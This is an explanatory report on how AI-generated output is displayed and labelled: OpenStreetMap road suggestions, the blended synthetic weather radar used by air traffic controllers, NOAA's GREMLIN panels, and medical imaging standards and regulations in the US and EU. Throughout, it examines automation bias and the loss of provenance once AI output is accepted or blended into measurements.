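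All these experiments compared an editor with AI suggestions to one without. None varied the colour, thickness or transparency of the suggestions, so there is no evidence that magenta leads to better decisions than another colour would. An experiment in Ghana addresses acceptance more directly. HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping* describes how 37 student mappers edited Meta's AI roads in areas they knew, some unaware that others were editing the same area. The researchers want to know whether people improve the AI's roads, make them worse or approve them out of trust. They have not yet reported the results.

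### What remains after acceptance

Once a mapper clicks "Use This Feature", Rapid treats the road like any other new one. The next person to open the area sees it in white among the roads people drew by hand. The mapper knows what the machine drew, but later viewers may not. In a blended radar image, the source of each part can be hard to see from the start.

The magenta showed that a machine had drawn the road and that nobody had accepted it yet. Once someone accepts the road, the magenta is removed, even though the line is still machine-drawn.

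A model that has mistaken one dry riverbed for a road has probably made the same mistake elsewhere, so anyone who finds such an error would want a list of the other roads that came from that model. If the mapper checked a road carefully, its origin may no longer matter much, and volunteers make mistakes too.

OpenStreetMap can preserve some of this information in tags, which are short labels on a road or on a changeset (a group of edits uploaded together). DrishT, writing for Facebook's mapping team in *DrishT's Comments*, explained that the team began tagging individual roads as well as changesets after community members asked for a more specific way to identify its data.

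| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tag on the road | The source of the satellite photograph, such as "maxar" | Whether a person or a machine traced the road |
| Tags on the changeset | The editor, the hashtag #MapWithAI and the images used | Which roads in the changeset began as suggestions |

For example, mwakram added a service road with Rapid in *Changeset: 90980594*. The record has the #MapWithAI hashtag, but the images it lists are ordinary satellite and street-level photographs. Readers cannot tell whether mwakram accepted a magenta AI suggestion or drew the road by hand.

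According to the wiki, changesets by people outside Facebook's organised projects often lack even the hashtag, although the editor's name may still show that they used Rapid. Mappers correct roads before uploading them and never upload the suggestions they reject, so the map's database holds neither the AI's original line nor a count of rejections. Nobody could calculate over-reliance or under-reliance from this database, whereas a hospital might calculate both from a log of accepted and rejected AI findings.

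Where the tags survive, software can use them to make AI roads visually distinct again. Facebook's reviewers checked their colleagues' work in JOSM with a custom drawing style that distinguished AI roads from those already on the map. An ordinary viewer could have the same option, but only for roads with suitable tags.

Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap* summarises a study in which researchers could often identify AI-generated buildings by their source tags. The study also found that people modified these buildings less often than others. That could mean the outlines were good, or that nobody had looked at them again.

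### Trying to detect AI roads from their shape

If the tags are missing, the spacing of points along a road might indicate whether AI generated it. Editors store a road as a chain of points, or nodes, joined by straight segments. People tend to space the nodes unevenly, while programs space them more regularly. *Discerning Undeclared AI-Generated Data in OpenStreetMap* reports this difference between roads generated by Microsoft's AI and roads drawn by volunteers.

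Andorful, Herfort and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping*, tested whether machine-learning models could use such patterns to find AI-assisted roads already in OpenStreetMap. The data came from Malaysia and Tanzania and included both AI-generated and traditionally mapped roads, according to Frančula (2026) in *Roads Generated by Artificial Intelligence in OpenStreetMap*. The models were most accurate on AI roads that no person had edited, and less accurate on those that mappers had accepted and uploaded. Timing information improved the results, but Andorful and colleagues warned that such patterns change and may soon stop working.

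The drop in accuracy makes sense, because every node a mapper moves makes the road look more like a person's work. A detector would therefore tend to find the roads that people changed least, which include suggestions that someone approved without looking and suggestions that were right to begin with.

Even a fairly accurate detector would mislabel many hand-drawn roads. Suppose 100 of 1,000 roads began as AI suggestions, and the detector finds 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 90 AI roads and 90 hand-drawn ones. That might be good enough for choosing which roads to recheck, but not for labelling roads as AI on a public map.

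Andorful and colleagues also analysed what OpenStreetMap contributors had written about AI. State of the Map Europe's *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping* (2025), a summary of Andorful's conference talk, reports that many contributors valued AI's speed in poorly mapped areas. But they objected to treating its output as authoritative, and worried about mapping without local knowledge and about the influence of large companies. They wanted standard tags on AI-assisted roads, or a marker on each changeset. Tockner's *Measuring the Impact of AI Adoption on the Sustainability of OpenStreetMap* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, there was still no consistent system for this, and map users often could not tell human, AI-generated and AI-assisted data apart.

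Untagged errors can also spread to later AI models. Facebook AI trained its worldwide road model on roads already in OpenStreetMap, so a riverbed that a mapper accepts as a road today could be used to train another model. Nesta reports that a model trained on free open data for HOT's experiment reproduced the errors in that data. With a reliable tag, developers could leave AI-assisted roads out of the training data or check them first. The simplest time to add the tag is when the mapper clicks "Use This Feature", because the software still has a record then of which line the AI drew.

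## Weather radar: estimates blended into measurements

A mapper using Rapid can see which roads the AI suggested until she accepts them. Air traffic controllers who use the Offshore Precipitation Capability (OPC) can never see which parts of the picture are a model's estimates, because the software merges them with radar measurements before displaying it.

American weather radars stand on land and reach at most 230 kilometres, according to the National Weather Service. *Convective Weather*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says the agency manages over 22 million square miles of oceanic airspace beyond them. The FAA runs US air traffic control, and its controllers need to know about storms there because pilots change course to avoid them. Croft's *New Weather Technology Helps Forecasters in Puerto Rico* describes a pilot over the Gulf of Mexico who asked to deviate 10 to 20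 miles from his course and ended up 100 miles off it, in military airspace. In 2011, Miami controllers formally asked the FAA to look for a way to get radar-like coverage offshore. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, built the Offshore Precipitation Capability (OPC) in response.

### Learning what radar would show

OPC estimates two things that controllers normally get from radar. One is the amount of liquid water in the column of air above each point, which stands in for the intensity of precipitation and has six levels. The other is the height of the storm. Veillette, Iskenderian and colleagues (2016), in *The Offshore Precipitation Capability*, explain how they trained and applied the first version:

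1. They sampled points in the southeastern United States, where radar coverage is good, over a year. A third of the points had no precipitation, a third had levels 1 or 2, and a third had level 3 or higher.
2. For each point they collected recent lightning strikes, satellite images in one visible and four infrared bands, and weather-model fields such as humidity and forecast rain.
3. They trained a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, to predict the radar value from the other data. Night had its own version, because visible images are useless in the dark.
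4. They ran the trained model over the sea, where the other data exist but radar does not.

The last step assumes that lightning and clouds indicate the same thing over water as over land. By 2019 MIT Lincoln Laboratory had begun using neural networks to combine the data, according to its paper *Creating Synthetic Radar Imagery Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), but these also have to be trained on data from places with radar.

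### A value that neither source gave

The software then stitches the estimate to the radar picture with a weighted average at each point:

shown value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × radar

The weight *w* depends on the distance to the nearest radar. It is at or near 0 close by and rises smoothly to 1 towards the limit of the radar's range. Suppose that at some point *w* is one half, the radar reads 40 and the model estimates 60. The screen shows 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50, a value that neither the radar nor the model gave.

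The viewer can't recover the radar reading and the estimate from the blended value, just as with a translucent overlay on an X-ray, which follows the same formula. The 50 could also come from a radar and a model that agree on 50, or from a radar reading of 20 and an estimate of 80, so a serious disagreement looks the same as perfect agreement. The viewer can't pick out the estimate by colour either, because OPC's two layers use the same colours.

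Averaging can still make sense. A radar beam gets higher above the ground as it travels, because the Earth curves, so distant readings are less reliable. If the radar and the model have independent errors of the same typical size, an equal average has a typical error about 29% smaller than either one's. But if the beam passes over the rain and the radar reads 0 while the model correctly estimates 60, the screen shows 30 and understates the storm.

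### Why the developers wanted no visible join

Veillette and colleagues describe the result as a "seamless radar mosaic". One benefit is that controllers don't have to learn a second scale, because OPC uses the six colours they know from radar, from light green to purple.

A hard join could also create a false edge. OPC draws storms larger and softer than radar does, so a storm lying across the limit of radar coverage would seem to change shape there, and a controller might mistake the change for a feature of the weather. Leaving the area blank would be worse, because an empty patch of screen can look like clear sky. The 2016 report includes a radar picture with nothing offshore, although lightning detectors had recorded flashes there. Randy Bass, an FAA meteorologist quoted by Croft, said that on moving from radar coverage into a gap "you see the importance of continuity".

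When estimates are blended into radar measurements, the controller can't see where measurement ends. If she could, she might trust a gap between two storms that was measured by radar and allow a wider margin for a similar gap that was estimated. With one continuous picture, she has to apply the same level of trust to all of it. Filled-in values in a chart raise the same problem, but misreading a chart is less likely to endanger aircraft.

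### Errors over land and at sea

Veillette and colleagues compared OPC with land radar in the summer of 2015. They counted a match if OPC showed the same kind of weather within 5 kilometres:

| | Precipitation at level 3 or higher | Storms 30,000 feet or taller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the radar's area that OPC detected | 63% | 72% |
| Area OPC showed, compared with radar | 87% | 103% |

These averages imply that more than a quarter of the heavy precipitation on OPC had no match on radar. Yet Veillette and colleagues concluded that OPC rarely shows a false storm that would matter to aircraft. Both could be true if most of the excess was at the edges of real storms. Pilots would then take longer detours, but the 37% that OPC missed is potentially more dangerous. Detection was worse at night and in heavy rain with little lightning.

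The detection rates come from land, where controllers already have radar. To test OPC over the sea, the researchers compared it with radar on a NASA satellite, choosing 20 passes over the Gulf of Mexico and 20 over the Caribbean. OPC's values were generally higher than the satellite's, even in the strongest storms. Storms over the sea tend to have weaker updraughts than the ones OPC was trained on, which would make its estimates too high. But heavy rain also weakens the satellite radar's beam, so its readings may have been too low. All these tests used OPC's estimates before stitching, so they don't measure errors in the blended zone.

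AVweb's *FAA Developing Non-Radar Weather Tracking* gives OPC's accuracy as over 90%. That need not contradict the 63%, because most of the sea has no storm over it at any given moment. If accuracy includes correct predictions of no storm, it will be high even if the model misses a third of the heavy rain.

### The trial in control centres

In 2017 controllers began using OPC in Houston, Miami, Puerto Rico and New York, and at the national command centre in Virginia. Croft reports that they saw it on a separate monitor without aircraft positions. They could tell a pilot where OPC showed weather but not how intense it was, though they could report intensities from the radar on their main displays.

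The separate monitor indicated the source of the picture as a whole, and under the rule on intensity, controllers were to treat that picture with more caution. Controllers could also compare the two screens and suspect that a storm was an estimate if only OPC showed it. They would lose that comparison if the blended picture were put on the main display.

There is no sign that the OPC picture marks the limit of radar coverage, and the FAA's and the laboratory's published descriptions mention no line or shading for it. The 2016 report shades the radar's range in grey, but on the radar-only picture. A conference poster by Iskenderian, Veillette and colleagues, *Satellite Data Applications for Offshore Aviation Weather*, maps good, degraded and absent coverage, again separately from OPC's output. The developers therefore had the information needed to draw a coverage line.

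Users were enthusiastic about OPC. Matthew Deak, a manager at the Miami centre, called it "remarkably accurate" in areas where controllers previously had no picture, though they had little besides pilots' reports to check it against there. Matthew Tucker, the controllers' union's weather representative, valued knowing how far a storm extended because it let him predict which way pilots would turn.

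The questionnaire for users, NATCA's *Offshore Precipitation Capability* (2018), asked how accurate OPC's locations and intensities appeared and how often pilots' reports differed from them. It didn't ask whether controllers could tell estimates from radar. *Using Human Factors to Optimize Aviation Weather Products* (Alvidrez, Kemler and colleagues) says a later FAA assessment found that OPC helped people plan traffic and coordinate routes more precisely. It doesn't report what users thought about the missing boundary between estimates and radar. None of these results show how often controllers acted on a wrong estimate, so the extent of over-reliance is unknown.

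The FAA reports that OPC was still a prototype on a website as of February 2025. It had gained an eight-hour forecast that blends the projected movement of OPC's storms with a weather model, adding a second layer of mixing.

### Ways to mark the limit of coverage

Some cockpit displays already mark where radar data stop. Garmin's *NEXRAD (FIS-B)* describes a white hatched boundary around regional radar coverage. An older Garmin manual, hosted by ManualsOnline, also has grey shading for places inside the boundary where data are missing. But these displays show no estimate on the other side of the line. OPC would need a mark that separates two kinds of coloured weather:

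| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage line | Hides almost nothing | Suggests a sharp limit where the blend is gradual |
| Shading or hatching | Can grow stronger as the estimate's weight rises | Can obscure the colours that show intensity |
| Different palette for estimates | Hard to overlook | Adds a second scale and a false edge inside storms |
| Switch to radar only | Shows the measurements unaltered | Works only if people use it, and blank areas may look clear |

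Nobody appears to have tested any of these on OPC, or compared how people respond to right and wrong estimates with each. Two thin lines might be the easiest to try, one where the estimate starts to affect the picture and one where it fully replaces the radar data. The software already calculates *w* at every point, so it could draw both. It could also show the radar value and the estimate separately when a controller points at a storm.

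Any line separating measurements from estimates would have to reflect which radars are currently working. When Hurricane Maria disabled the San Juan radar on September 20, 2017, forecasters in Puerto Rico used OPC in its place, alongside satellite images and other sources. A line based on the previous day's radar coverage would have mislabeled OPC's estimates as measurements.

### The Air Force's global version

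A coverage line matters less where there is hardly any radar, and most of the world has no radar coverage (Veillette and Iskenderian, 2019). The US Air Force paid the laboratory to extend OPC to the whole world as Global Synthetic Weather Radar. The global system is trained on data from NASA's satellite radar and produces forecasts up to 12 hours ahead. One intended user was a squadron that forecasts for the Middle East, according to the 557th Weather Wing's *machine learning opportunity for global weather radar*.

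Air Force forecasters judged the system's pictures of four tropical cyclones and of mountain regions on three continents. They were encouraged, but Hopper's *Global Synthetic Weather Radar* describes the cyclone analysis as subjective and gives no error rates. Hopper's follow-up article, *Machine-learning radar closing the gap to operations*, says the system was "not yet ready for operations" and would supplement radar rather than replace it. In January 2021, the Air Force awarded a contract to move the system from research into operations (SatNews, *NextGen Federal Systems Secures USAF Global Synthetic Weather Radar (GSWR) Contract*, 2021).

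The word "synthetic" in the name is a warning about the picture as a whole, and OPC's name has no such warning. But by 2024 the developers were also training the model against a second network that learns to tell synthetic pictures from real ones. This training makes the output look more like radar, and may remove the softness that could otherwise help users recognize an estimate.

### Separate panels in 2025 and 2026

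The US weather agency NOAA has tested a display that keeps estimates separate from measurements. GREMLIN is a neural network that estimates radar from satellite images and lightning. *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Thiel, 2025) describes how 17 forecasters used it to issue practice warnings for real storms. GREMLIN had its own panel, and other panels showed the radar mosaic, the satellite images and the lightning.

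Forecasters could see both the estimate and the measurement, so they could say how the two differed. In half of 50 survey responses, they reported that GREMLIN's estimates were 5 to 10 dBZ (the unit of radar echo strength) lower than radar in the core of storms, and they did not report higher estimates in any response. Part of the gap came from a mistake in scaling the lightning data during the first two weeks. Several forecasters also found GREMLIN's image too smooth.

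They adjusted their use of GREMLIN to the radar available. When they rated the day's radar as terrible or absent, they always called GREMLIN at least moderately useful. They usually rated GREMLIN lower when the radar was better. OPC's blended picture makes this kind of selective trust difficult, though no group in the test saw a blended version for comparison.

Separate panels don't stop people from reading too much into an estimate. Forecasters said GREMLIN had influenced 22 of their 63 reported warnings. In one of these, for a storm over North Carolina, they thought they saw a hook, a shape that can indicate a tornado on real radar, and added "tornado possible" to the warning. Each cell in GREMLIN's grid is 2 kilometres across and its output is smooth, so a hook there is weak evidence of a tornado. Thiel doesn't report whether the warning proved right.

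In a small experiment within the same test, forecasters tried to tell real satellite footage from animations made by MesoAnywhere, a program that creates satellite pictures for the minutes between real ones. Most could, except in one example that was half synthetic and half real. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that mixing the two makes estimates harder to recognise, even for experts who are looking for them.

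For spring 2026, NOAA's *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration Proposal* (2026) again listed MesoAnywhere as a separately named product to compare with real imagery, along with simulated pictures from a future satellite.

### Filling gaps without changing measurements

A model can avoid an ugly join without blending its estimates into the measurements. *RadarFill* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that fills holes in Chinese radar mosaics and leaves every valid measurement unchanged. The model's final step uses OPC's formula, but the weight can only be 0 or 1, so where the radar reads 40 and the model estimates 60, the result is 40.

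RadarFill starts from random noise and refines it in 200 steps. At each step it puts the measurements back in, with noise added to match that step, so that the estimates fit them. A file called a mask records which cells contain measurements.

The filled cells still need a visible mark, because their errors are largest where storms are strongest. Huang and colleagues hid parts of real mosaics and had the model restore them. On average, the estimates were too low by 2.0 dBZ where the original showed at least 15 dBZ, and by 8.9 dBZ where it showed at least 45 dBZ. A forecaster who mistook these estimates for measurements would underestimate a severe storm.

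A display could use the mask to outline or hatch exactly those cells. The researchers tested whether the filled values were accurate and whether they improved short-term forecasts, but not whether forecasters could tell filled values from measurements.

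## Standards and laws on displaying AI results

RadarFill's mask keeps measurements and estimates apart in one program, and IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) is a medical imaging standard that does this across many programs. IHE, or Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise, specifies how medical imaging systems exchange data and calls each specification a profile. The AIR profile is still in "trial implementation", according to IHE's overview page, *AI Results*, so companies can build products to it, but IHE may change it after testing. According to IHE Europe's *AIR_Test_Data*, a monitor at IHE's test events sits down at each company's display and checks what it can do.

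### AI output in its own files

Hospitals keep medical images in a file format called DICOM. A program that follows the profile leaves the X-ray file alone and writes new files that refer to it:

1. The archive stores the X-ray.
2. The AI program analyses it and writes a result file. This might contain the finding "nodule", the coordinates of a box and a reference to the X-ray.
3. The program adds the manufacturer, name and version of each algorithm it used, and an identifier that should change with every update.
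4. The archive stores the result file with the X-ray.
5. When a radiologist opens the examination, her viewing software fetches both files and draws the box over the image.

The AI-generated box is never part of the X-ray file, so the viewer can hide it by not drawing it. The viewer can also show which program produced the box. Heat maps work the same way, except that their values go into their own image-like file.

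A viewer that gives AI output its own colour has to read the fields that identify the algorithm. The file type alone does not show that AI produced a result, because a scanner can write files of the same types.

A simpler method is to save a copy of the X-ray with the marks burned into it. The marks replace the pixels beneath them, so the radiologist can't hide them in that copy. She can open the original if the archive still has it, but she has to compare two images.

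IHE left burned-in copies out of the profile because other software cannot read the findings in them, for example to fill in a report. IHE also noted the counterargument that any viewer can show these copies with little or no extra work. Companies may still produce them alongside the separate files.

### What the viewer must be able to do

The profile's display rules are in a part called RAD-136. A viewer must:

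- tell the user that results are available
- show each result completely and unambiguously, without excessive interaction
- make clear which image a result applies to
- be able to draw each result over that image
- let the user choose which results to draw, if any
- let the user separate results that would cover each other
- make available the name, version, manufacturer and identifier of the algorithm, and the date and time of the result.

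The viewer must also show the boundary of a marked region and let the user turn each region on or off. It must be able to show a heat map alone or over the image, and let the user control how the two blend. The radiologist therefore controls *a* in the blending formula for translucent overlays.

These rules settle only part of each of the four design choices:

| | What RAD-136 requires | What it leaves open |
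|---|---|---|
| Provenance cue | The algorithm's identity is available | Whether anything visible marks a result as AI output |
| Placement | The viewer can draw results over the image | Whether it does so by default |
| Occlusion | The user can hide results and adjust heat maps | Line width, fill and starting opacity |
| Timing | The user learns that results exist | Whether they appear before she has read the image |

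A viewer could meet every requirement and still open each X-ray with an opaque heat map over it.

IHE acknowledges that the form of a location mark may affect how well people perform, and that a viewer may therefore need to draw marks as the AI's vendor prescribes. But the result file has no place for the vendor's instructions, and RAD-136 does not specify the form either. If a company tests its program with thin circles but a hospital's viewer draws solid arrows, the test results might no longer apply.

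The rules also allow a viewer that cannot show a result to warn the user, make a note in a log or do nothing. A radiologist could mistake the unmarked image for a sign that the AI found nothing. The profile does ask AI programs to record negative findings, such as "pneumonia absent", so that a viewer can distinguish an analysis that found nothing from one that never ran.

### Suggestions that are not binding

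An appendix to the profile describes "hypothetical behaviors," none of them required. A viewer might initially hide normal or low-confidence results. It might highlight a lesion that has grown since the last examination. It might hold back the results of a program approved only as a second reader, because showing them from the start would defeat the approved use.

To do this, the viewer needs information on how each algorithm may be used. IHE decided not to put that information in the result files because it could change later. The viewer could instead look up the algorithm's identifier in a table kept by the hospital.

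Holding back a result is compatible with the rule that users must know results exist if the AI records negative findings as well as positive ones. Users then can't tell from a notice that a result is ready whether the finding is positive or negative.

Another idea in the appendix is to show conclusions first and details on request. In IHE's example, two programs analyse a chest CT scan and produce 43 separate items, including the size, location and margin of each of eight nodules. The viewer might first display only two items, an overall score for lung cancer risk and the finding "pneumonia present". This would reduce clutter, but the radiologist would see the AI's conclusion before examining the scan. Hiding only the marks did not prevent automation bias in Gommers' second mammography experiment.

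### A record of what people accept and reject

IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), also in trial implementation, describes how to record a person's rating of each AI result. According to Kämmerer (2025), the need for this became apparent at a four-day test event in Trieste in 2024, where 15 people from nine organisations tried to fit AI into radiologists' reporting work. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) includes both profiles in a single reporting workflow.

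The radiologist can accept, modify or reject a result, or add one that the AI missed. The record can also show that nobody assessed a result, or that someone tried to assess it and could not. Software may also assess results.

Suppose the AI reports three findings. The radiologist accepts one, corrects another, rejects the third and adds a fourth. The software then creates or changes three things:

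1. A new result file contains the accepted, corrected and added findings.
2. A separate rating file lists all four findings with their ratings.
3. A rejection note tells the archive to hide the AI's original file from ordinary clinical use. People checking the AI's quality can still retrieve it.

Doctors who open the examination later therefore see only the findings that the radiologist confirmed. The new file also identifies the original AI program, whereas a road in OpenStreetMap can lose any record of its AI origin once a mapper accepts it.

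A radiologist cannot accept or reject AI findings individually when they are burned into the image. If a copy of an X-ray has three marks and one is wrong, the radiologist can only accept or reject the whole picture.

A hospital could use the ratings to monitor how often the AI is right, but they depend on the judgement of people whom the AI may have influenced. Suppose that each of the 100 outputs in the earlier example of displays A and B is a finding. 80 of them are correct, but viewers accept 86 with display A and 74 with display B. IHE's formula for the share of correct findings counts accepted findings as true and rejected ones as false. The AI would therefore score higher with display A (86%) than with display B (74%), even though display A led people to accept half of its errors.

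IHE says the profile does not ensure that ratings are correct. The record includes the basis of each rating, which can be agreement with a written report, one person's assessment or several people's. But the record has no code for whether the person had formed an opinion before seeing the AI output. A hospital that wanted to measure over-reliance would have to record that separately and confirm the right answer by other means, such as a biopsy.

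One of the suggested warning measures needs careful interpretation because it leaves out rejected findings. It divides accepted findings by the total of accepted and modified findings. If radiologists accepted 80 findings, modified five and rejected 15, the measure would be 94%. A companion measure of incorrect results, which counts the rejections, would be 24%.

### Independent review in US law

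In the United States, independent review is one of the conditions that can exempt software from regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created the exemption for some software that supports medical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it. The FDA issued the current version on January 29, 2026, to replace one from January 6. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, exempt software must meet four conditions:

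1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Programs that analyse X-rays, mammograms or colonoscopy video fail the first condition, so they are medical devices no matter how easy their output is to check. The guidance specifically mentions computer-aided detection and software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule.

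The FDA may choose not to enforce its medical device rules for software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a recommended diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. If the software also analyses the image, the rules apply in full.

For software that could qualify, the FDA's advice on the fourth condition is mostly about explanations. Developers should describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how the algorithm works, and what data and studies support it. The software should also point out missing, corrupted or unexpected input, so a doctor should be able to find out that a laboratory value was missing. Many charts with filled-in values do not show this. The guidance warns against information overload and recommends showing the information most relevant to the decision first. It does not discuss the output's colour or position,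 or whether it may cover other data.

The FDA describes two forms of automation bias, following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice appeared, as when a radiologist overlooks a cancer that the AI did not mark. It also says the bias increases when people must act urgently, because they have too little time to consider other information. Software meant for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth condition.

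*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA previously placed the time limit under the third condition. Covington says that moving it left the overall approach unchanged, and that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, also stresses that the underlying law is the same.

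The guidance is not legally binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways. The FDA can be much more specific about individual devices, as it was with its second-reader rule for early mammography CAD.

### Human oversight and marking in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, which includes most software that analyses medical images. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The Act specifically names automation bias as something they must be able to remain aware of.

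A switchable heat map, a panel beside the image and a second-reader display could all plausibly meet these requirements, and the Act does not rank them. It also relies heavily on awareness, which may not be enough. In Warden and colleagues' block-model experiment, most wrong arrows still misled people despite a warning.

Article 50 requires developers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. AI that assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter its input is exempt. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, and similar rules cover some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

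This article does not fit a box drawn on a real X-ray well, because the program has not generated a synthetic image. It fits a report drafted by AI better, but a mark that only software can detect does not help a radiologist unless her viewer makes it visible. IHE's algorithm fields have the same limitation.

In the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from August 2, 2026, and Article 14 applies to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the medical device date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. It also proposed giving providers of generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to add detectable marks. Developers need to check the latest amended text for the dates that apply to their products.

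The Commission has also worked on a voluntary code of practice for Article 50. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon for deepfakes and AI-written text. The icon is closer to a visible provenance cue than anything in Article 14, but it is meant for published content rather than medical overlays.

IHE cites the Act as a reason to rate AI results for quality control. IHE also suggests that hospitals may need to restrict who can see unrated results, but leaves the decision to each hospital.

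### The case for leaving appearance to designers

There are good reasons not to prescribe a colour or position. A mark that suits an X-ray may not suit a stained skin slide or live video. IHE says it leaves most details of presentation open because AI results vary, and it does not want to discourage companies from devising better displays.

The evidence is also too thin to support detailed rules. For example, Hong and colleagues' comparison of chest X-ray overlays did not analyse correct and incorrect AI output separately. A law based on it could have required heat maps without anyone knowing whether they increased over-reliance.

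Leaving every display choice to designers is a problem for people who use several products, because similar heat maps can mean opposite things. A rule for medical displays could require a legend without fixing the colours.

Regulators could also require developers to include wrong AI output when they test a display, and to report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. The FDA partly addresses this in its guidance, which says developers may need usability tests to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. But that advice is for software seeking the exemption, which programs that analyse images cannot get.
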